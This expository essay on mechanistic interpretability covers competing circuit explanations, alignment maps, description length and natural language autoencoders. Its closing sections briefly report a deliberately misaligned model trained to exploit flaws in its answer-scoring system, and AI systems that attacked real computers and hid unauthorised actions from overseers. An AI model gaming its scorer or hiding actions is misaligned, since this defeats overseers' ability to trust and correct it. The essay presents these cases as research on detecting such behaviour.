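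The two groups agree that the roles of v and h₃ depend on the basis. Makelov and colleagues rewrite the toy network with v as one axis and (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3 as the others. In these coordinates, v carries x to the output, the second axis varies without affecting the output, and the third is always zero. Now h₃, rather than v, is the mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. The hidden layer has no nonlinear function and therefore no privileged basis, so there is no fact about whether x really travels through h₃ or v for an experiment to find.

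Makelov and colleagues argue that GPT-2 is different, because a change of basis that made the MLP direction look natural would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and these parts of a model have different functions. They concede that the MLP could contain two pathways that carry the name's position and normally cancel out, but they think it unlikely that nearly every such layer contains a pair that cancels almost exactly. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example of such a pair as an interesting discovery about the network.

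They don't think the GPT-2 result is such a case, because the patch switched only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They also criticise the measure of preference because it can fall by half without changing the answer. This happens, for example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the wrong name has the rest. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, and that three with an effect this large could together switch the answer.

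The disagreement about GPT-2 is narrower than the argument over the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they switched about 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and about 4% by patching the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the name's position. The remaining dispute is whether the direction in the MLP is an artefact of the search or a real pathway that normally cancels out. The experiment with random weights favours the artefact view, because finding a direction is poor evidence about what the trained layer does if one can also be found in a random layer.

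### Matching a network to an algorithm

DAS is a form of causal abstraction, which tests a whole algorithm instead of a single feature. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables and accepts it if swapping values inside the network has the same effect as swapping the values of the corresponding variables in the algorithm.

For example, suppose a network is given two pairs of items and must answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. For A, A, B, C, the answer is no because only the first pair matches. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. If we replace its result for the first pair with the one from another input, D, E, F, F, both pairs now count as not matching, so the algorithm's answer changes to yes. If the network follows this algorithm, swapping the corresponding part of its activations should also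 change its answer to yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

The test needs an alignment map, which matches each variable to part of the activations. In the usual version, the map is a reversible function φ that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to each variable. The researcher applies φ, swaps one variable's coordinates, applies the inverse of φ, and runs the rest of the network. The variables are groups of neurons if φ leaves the activations unchanged and sets of directions if φ is a rotation, as in DAS, so the researcher's choice of a family of maps determines what kind of variables the explanation can use.

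### Maps that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network that meets five conditions:

- It is possible to number all the inputs, as with texts or digital images.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one set of activations that produces it.
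- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for modern networks, though some can fail. They proved that the second one almost always holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding.

To see why the result holds, suppose we want to show that a network compares the left pair first, whether or not it does. Since each input produces different activations, we can build a map with one coordinate for whether the left pair is equal and the others for the input's number. Swapping the first coordinate between inputs may put "unequal" next to the number of an input whose left pair is equal. No real input has these coordinates, so we can have the inverse map send them to activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

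The map then computes the comparison, and the network only turns the activations we chose into an answer. Some philosophers have similarly argued that almost any physical system can be said to run any program.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that it can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, using reversible neural networks for the nonlinear ones. They tested these maps on a three-layer MLP that did the task with two pairs with more than 99% accuracy. With rotations, accuracy under swaps dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons are easy to locate only in the earlier layers. With nonlinear maps, accuracy under swaps was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared.

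The maps also worked on networks that could not do the task. With the most complex map, an untrained MLP reached more than 80%. For the task with two names, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. Only models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. An untrained model has no strategy for the task, so the map must have supplied one.

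One candidate algorithm for the two pairs begins by copying the first item. In practice, no map got it much above 50%, even though, by the theorem, a perfect one exists. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the size of their maps.

### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with rotations rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. Accuracy with an eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect before and throughout training. The rotations therefore seem to have measured something about the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Their rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task.

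Restricting the map also assumes something about how networks represent things. If a network stores a variable along a curve or as a product of two directions, a rotation may miss it. For example, a researcher who tested Othello-GPT with rotations and only the labels "black" and "white" might have concluded that it does not represent the board.

A different remedy is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy on the new names was low, as one would expect if it had memorised the training names. Wu and colleagues argue that DAS should also be tested on new cases, and criticise Makelov and colleagues for using a single pair of facts to both train and test each direction in their factual recall experiment.

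Both remedies guard against maps that work like lookup tables, but not against dormant pathways. In the toy network, v is a single direction, and patching along it gives the right output for every pair of numbers. The MLP direction in GPT-2 was also linear, and Makelov and colleagues measured its effect on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. Requiring patching to switch a high share of answers would have excluded the GPT-2 direction, but not v.

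A comparison with an untrained network is useful because it shows how much of the score the map can achieve alone. Researchers who train probes on activations faced a similar difficulty, and some checked how well their probes could memorise arbitrary labels. According to Sutter and colleagues, probing researchers never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

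Competing explanations can also arise without flexible maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) restricted the maps to groups of neurons, in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Each network had two inputs and two small hidden layers, and learned one or more logic gates. The main example was XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

They searched in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran parts of the network in isolation and kept every part that still got all the answers right. They then looked for interpretations, which label each neuron in the circuit with a logic gate that fits its activations. In the algorithm-first search, they started with formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that matched a formula's variables under every swap.

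In one network with three neurons in each hidden layer, they found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, more than 45,000 in total. The algorithm-first search tested only two formulas on this network. Both passed, with 159 ways of assigning their variables to neurons. Méloux and colleagues then varied the setup:

| Change | Circuit-first search | Algorithm-first search |
|---|---|---|
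| From 2 to 5 neurons per hidden layer | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 interpretations | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 assignments |
| More gates learned at once, up to four | Fewer interpretations | Fewer assignments |
| Noise in the training inputs | Circuits fall from 52 to 29 on average, interpretations rise from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
| Less balanced training inputs | More circuits and more interpretations | No significant change |
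| Training to a loss of 10⁻⁵ or less | No clear change | Slightly fewer formulas pass |

Across networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid assignment and none had exactly one interpretation. The numbers for the circuit-first search are underestimates because the larger circuits took too long to search. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

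Méloux and colleagues describe most of these explanations as incompatible, but some are only restatements of others. In a network whose results they list in full, one formula is "at least one input is 1, and not both are", and another is "it is false that both or neither are 1". These are logically equivalent, and the valid assignments map their variables to the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 reversed.

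Other differences come from forcing activations into two categories. One neuron has an activation between 0.777 and 0.987 when both inputs are 0. An interpretation with a threshold of 0.777 labels this activation 1, and one with a threshold of 0.987 labels it 0. Neither label describes this intermediate value well.

The 85 circuits need not conflict either. The search tested only whether a circuit works in isolation, which can be true of all 85 at once. They conflict if an analyst claims that one of them is the mechanism the full network relies on. To support that claim, the analyst would also need to show that the network fails without that circuit, which completeness measures. This test would probably exclude many of the 85, but it does not always leave only one candidate. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, both v and h₃ pass it.

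### Which rivals survive

If an explanation predicts the result of an intervention, the intervention can refute it. If GPT-2 relied on the layer 8 MLP to carry the name's position, patching the whole layer should have pushed the model towards the wrong name, but it pushed the model slightly the other way. A missing effect is not always conclusive because, as Makelov and colleagues note, backup components can become active when a researcher disables the primary ones. Interventions are also useful for refuting claims that a component is necessary or that a circuit is sufficient, as long as the claim specifies what replaces the ablated activations.

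If two explanations are translations of each other, they predict the same result for every intervention, so no intervention can separate them. Rival explanations can also both survive testing if nobody has tried an intervention for which their predictions differ, as happened in the first tests of the coset explanation for permutation networks.

Even when such an intervention exists, its result may not bear on what the network normally does. In the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues list, one neuron receives two signals, "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". In one interpretation, the neuron is on if either signal is on. In another, it copies the first signal. The two agree on every input because the second signal is never on without the first. Forcing the first signal off and the second on would rule out one interpretation, but no input puts the network in that state,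 just as no input makes h₂ equal to 2 in the toy network. The result would matter to someone who plans to edit the network, but the two interpretations make the same claim about how it computes XOR on real inputs.

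## How should one choose between explanations that fit equally well?

Several explanations can pass every test that researchers have run. Which to report depends partly on what an explanation should achieve, and researchers hold four main views on that.

### Four views of a good explanation

Realists hold that a network uses one particular decomposition, and that an explanation is right if it describes that decomposition. Cammarata takes this view of neurons, treating them as the network's own parts and not just as a convenient way to describe it. The best argument for realism comes from the philosophy of science. If a theory keeps making surprising predictions that turn out to be correct, it is probably at least partly true, because its success would otherwise be very unlikely. Tigges and colleagues, for example, used descriptions of neurons to write text that activated the neurons more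 strongly than any text in a huge corpus, which would be hard to do if the descriptions were artefacts. But this argument can't decide between explanations that make the same predictions, because it supports them equally.

Others accept only claims that survive a change of basis. Karasan requires this of any claim about the function a model computes. For example, moving the grid lines on a map changes two towns' grid references but not the distance between them, so only the distance is a fact about the towns. The difficulty is deciding which changes to allow. In a ReLU layer, the permitted linear changes only reorder and rescale the neurons, so "one neuron detects P" survives them all, but a similar claim about one axis of the residual stream doesn't survive a rotation. If we allowed every change that preserves the outputs, we could replace a network that sorts with an equally accurate one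 that counts, and no claim about the mechanism would survive.

Pragmatists ask whether an explanation helps predict or control behaviour. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress empirically. Nanda and Chughtai, who had reverse-engineered the modular addition and permutation networks, helped write the announcement. This approach appeals because a team can test whether a method catches a model misleading its users, but has no comparable test for whether the method has found the model's true parts.

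*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that methods that look inside a model then have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources, so work survives by winning this competition rather than by producing understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Usefulness also often fails to break ties, because two explanations that work equally well for predicting and steering a model are equally useful until someone finds a task on which they differ.

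### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a fourth view, in which an explanation is a statistical estimate. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. In interpretability, a dead salmon is an explanation that a method finds in a network the researcher knows has no relevant mechanism. For example, the activations of a BERT model with random weights seemed to encode whether each of 300 sentences from film reviews was positive.

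To say what an explanation is an estimate of, the researcher declares three things: the questions it should answer and how much each one counts (μ), the kinds of explanation allowed (E), and a measure of error (D). The risk of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The task is identifiable if only one explanation in E has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore, such as rotations.

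In one account of the two-neuron layer from the start, the answer depends on the sign of neuron 2, and in another it depends on whether p or q is above 1. If we ask only for the network's answers on P and Q, both accounts have a risk of 0. If we also ask for its answers on P and Q with neuron 1 set to zero, the threshold account gets both of the new questions wrong, so its risk rises to ½, while the sign account's risk stays at 0. Asking fewer questions can only make ties more common, at least when one of the explanations is perfect.

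Ties have two main sources. With probes and SAEs, many models often fit the same data, so it helps to allow fewer kinds of explanation. With ablation and patching, ties arise when a network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, so it helps to ask more questions, usually with more targeted interventions. If a tie remains, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of picking one.

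This is good advice on the other views too. A realist who wants the true decomposition needs evidence that singles it out, and a pragmatist's benchmark can also produce spurious explanations if it has no control. But analysts still choose μ, E and D, and could allow so few candidates that their preferred explanation is bound to be selected. Under the proposal, researchers only have to report this choice, so that readers can recognise it as an assumption.

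### Can any system be said to run any program?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam described an extreme form of this problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a simple kind. Suppose a program without inputs goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock changes slightly all the time, so over four seconds it passes through four different physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through the program's states in the right order. John Searle similarly argued that some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him matched the structure of WordStar, a word processor.

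David Chalmers replied in 1996 that matching one sequence of events is not enough. A system really runs a program only if it would also do the right thing in other situations, such as starting in another state or receiving another input. Putnam's labels don't cover what the rock would do in those situations.

Chalmers also saw that this requirement is too weak by itself. An object that kept a record of its inputs could still satisfy it under contrived labels, because the computation could be built into the labels. He therefore required the program's variables to correspond to separate parts of the system.

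The requirement that an explanation hold in other situations applies well to neural networks, because researchers can run the model on other inputs or swap values between runs. An explanation that merely relabels a few recorded activations will fail these tests. But different inputs nearly always produce different activations, so the activations also record the input, which is the kind of record that worried Chalmers. Sutter and colleagues fitted flexible alignment maps to untrained networks, and the maps still passed the swap tests by using this record.

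The remaining requirement, that the parts be separate, depends on the basis. Directly after a ReLU, the neurons are natural candidates for the parts. In the residual stream, the axes of any rotated basis are just as separate as those of the stored basis. So Chalmers's reply helps rule out contrived explanations, but we can't use it to decide which of two rotations a network uses.

### Controls and fair comparisons

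The easiest way to guard against contrived explanations is to run the same analysis on a system where it should fail. Testing an untrained copy of the network exposes methods that find structure in anything, or that pick up structure already present in the text, as happened with SAEs. Testing randomly rotated activations exposes methods that attribute to neurons a property that any axis would show.

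Suppose an analyst finds that the best neuron detects a concept with a score of 0.8, then repeats the search in 20 random rotations of the axes and gets a lower score each time. If the neurons were no different from other axes, they would have a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of scoring highest. This control requires no new training. De Varda and colleagues used such a control to show that the stored axes of language models are slightly special.

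*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating such controls a low bar. The threshold account of the two-neuron layer, for example, would easily beat an untrained network and still be wrong.

A comparison between rival explanations also has to describe each one in the vocabulary that suits it best. Networks trained on modular multiplication looked complicated until Nguyen reordered the numbers, and neurons seemed to need much larger circuits than SAE features until Arora and colleagues changed their method for measuring and selecting neurons. In both cases, the earlier comparison had measured how well the analysts' tools suited a vocabulary.

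Testing predictions on new inputs catches explanations that fit only the examples they were based on, such as the alignment maps that worked only for the names in their training data and the BERT neuron that seemed to encode song titles. The new inputs have to differ from the original examples in a relevant way, so more sentences from the same source may not be enough. The compact proofs for permutation networks go further by covering every possible input. But if two explanations make the same predictions on every input, the analyst has to choose between them using interventions or some preference such as simplicity.

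### Charging for the vocabulary

Simplicity is easy to fake if the vocabulary is free. An analyst could define a single term to mean "everything this network does" and give a one-word explanation. Total description length removes this advantage by adding up three costs, usually in bits:

total = stating the vocabulary + stating the explanation in it + correcting its errors

A list of 112 weights, one for each nonzero number modulo 113, takes 896 bits at 8 bits per weight. An analyst could make any such list look smooth by sorting it, but there are 112! possible orders, and specifying one takes about 606 bits. Describing the order therefore uses up most of the bits that sorting could save. Nguyen's order can be specified by choosing one of 48 generators, which takes about 6 bits given the rule for discrete logarithms.

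A vocabulary that takes many bits to specify can still be worth using. The embedding in Nguyen's network has 128 such lists, so a single order that made all of them simple would save many times the 606 bits needed to specify it.

Description length can also favour a mixture of vocabularies. A model might describe 1,000 animals by 50 attributes, such as size and furriness, with some circuits that read a single attribute and others that store facts about one animal. With a dictionary of attributes, "elephant" takes 50 numbers, or 400 bits at 8 bits each. Adding a term for every animal lengthens the dictionary by 400,000 bits, but "elephant" then takes only about 10 bits. The larger dictionary gives a shorter total description after roughly 1,000 mentions of animals.

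The example is a problem for realists who expect one dictionary to suit every circuit, and for anyone who hopes that description length will remove the analyst's choice. The explanation with the shortest description changes with the amount of text, and would change again if we stored the numbers less precisely. The total length also depends on the language in which we write the descriptions. A large difference in length is good evidence for the shorter explanation, but a small one may come from these choices. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a case with two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other, so no reasonable preference for simplicity can decide between them.

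### Checking every step

An explanation can predict a network's outputs correctly and still describe the wrong steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms for testing both the outputs and the steps. It treats the network and the explanation as programs with the same number of steps. A function α translates the network's activations into the explanation's variables, and γ translates those variables back into activations.

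For step i, let Tᵢ be the network's activations after that step and Hᵢ the variables the explanation has computed by then. Let hᵢ be the explanation's version of the step, and Rᵢ the rest of the network. Each equation must hold with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs.

| Axiom | Equation | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ) = Hᵢ | All steps so far give the right variables |
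| 2. Component equivalence | αᵢ(Tᵢ) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁)) | This step alone gives the right variables |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ)) = network's output | The network still works if the explanation does all steps so far |
| 4. Component replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁)))) = network's output | The network still works if the explanation does this step |

Axioms 1 and 3 are needed because small errors can accumulate across steps. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole sequence could be wrong on as many as 20%. According to Palumbo and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues' evidence for the Fourier algorithm resembles what axioms 2 and 4 require but leaves out 1 and 3. It therefore supports the individual steps better than the whole sequence.

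To run the tests, the analyst only has to run both programs on test inputs and count the mismatches. Palumbo and colleagues applied the tests to the modular addition network and to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. In their explanation, the second network first reads the formula's clauses and then tries possible values for the five variables. They report that both explanations satisfy the axioms.

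Axioms 1 and 2 would rule out an explanation that reaches the right answer through the wrong intermediate values, which a test that compares only outputs would not detect. But the axioms do not limit how complicated α and γ can be, so α and γ need the same restrictions as alignment maps. The axioms also work only for discrete variables, so an analyst who explains a model with a continuous curve would first have to divide the curve into steps.

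### Six principles

Hu and colleagues draw on similar problems in neuroscience to say what kind of evidence each claim needs. They number their principles from zero because the first applies to all the others:

- **0.** Every inference depends on how the researcher measured the system.
- **1.** The unit of explanation is a hypothesis.
- **2.** A network may represent information without using it.
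- **3.** Showing that a component affects behaviour does not show what it does.
- **4.** Knowing what each component does is not the same as knowing how they work together.
- **5.** Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and networks, then reconsider the unit they started with.

The neuroscience examples illustrate principles 3 and 4. Briefly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but if researchers remove the region permanently, the singing recovers. An analyst with only the first result might conclude that the region produces the song, when silencing it had actually disrupted other circuits.

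In mice, both halves of the brain show activity that predicts the animal's next movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay period ended. Together, these results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Neither experiment alone would have shown this, and in networks with backup components, silencing components only one at a time or only together would likewise not show how they back each other up.

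The six principles mainly help show which claim the evidence supports. They do not rank explanations, and a tie can remain after a researcher has followed them all. Principle 5 also partly resolves disputes about units. If SAE latents change between seeds but the space they span does not, the evidence supports a claim about the space better than one about any single latent. A stable result can still come from a bias that all the measurements share, which is why principle 0 comes first.

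### English as the vocabulary

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders take the pragmatist approach about as far as it can go, because their vocabulary is ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a short text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises

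loss = ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

An SAE has a similar loss, but it describes each vector with a list of numbers. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in a text. A further penalty helped keep the verbalizer's writing readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The text is therefore in English because the researchers chose English, and good reconstruction alone is not evidence that the model's activations have an English meaning.

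Some of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the explanations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. A secret code between the two copies would probably not have survived these changes. But the explanations also contained many false claims about the text the model had read, such as invented quotations, and these did not become rarer during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions were also more reliable.

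The main evidence for the method comes from checks that do not use the reconstruction score. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the other language long before the model switched, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data. This is strong evidence that the explanations were useful, because the researchers could confirm the hypothesis without trusting the autoencoder.

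Interventions gave more mixed results. To change a rhyme the model was planning, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout an explanation and changed related words too. They rebuilt the original and edited explanations as vectors and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Replacing the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited explanation had no effect in Opus 4.6.

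In another test, the model almost always gave an even number when asked for an odd one, because its instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation increased odd answers more than a random change did. This edit is more informative than the mouse edit because it did not contain the desired answer. But the model's behaviour in this test was sensitive to small details of the setup.

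The method also did well in a practical test, in which AI agents had to find out why a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the autoencoder, agents could find this cause without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help.

None of this shows how the model computes. The verbalizer is itself a large language model, so it may add its own inferences, and nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* concludes that such autoencoders fail for both understanding and monitoring models. The objection is stronger for understanding than for monitoring, where a tool that is often wrong can still be useful for finding things to check, as it was with the Russian answers. Treating the English sentences as the model's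 own vocabulary would be a mistake, but a pragmatist can use them without doing so.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved in the same direction. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey had also worked on the natural language autoencoders.

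One reason is that people may soon learn less from models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents need to know what the model was representing when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced the decision.

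These reasons concern which work is needed soonest. A realist could accept all of them and still believe that a network has one true decomposition and expect to find it eventually.
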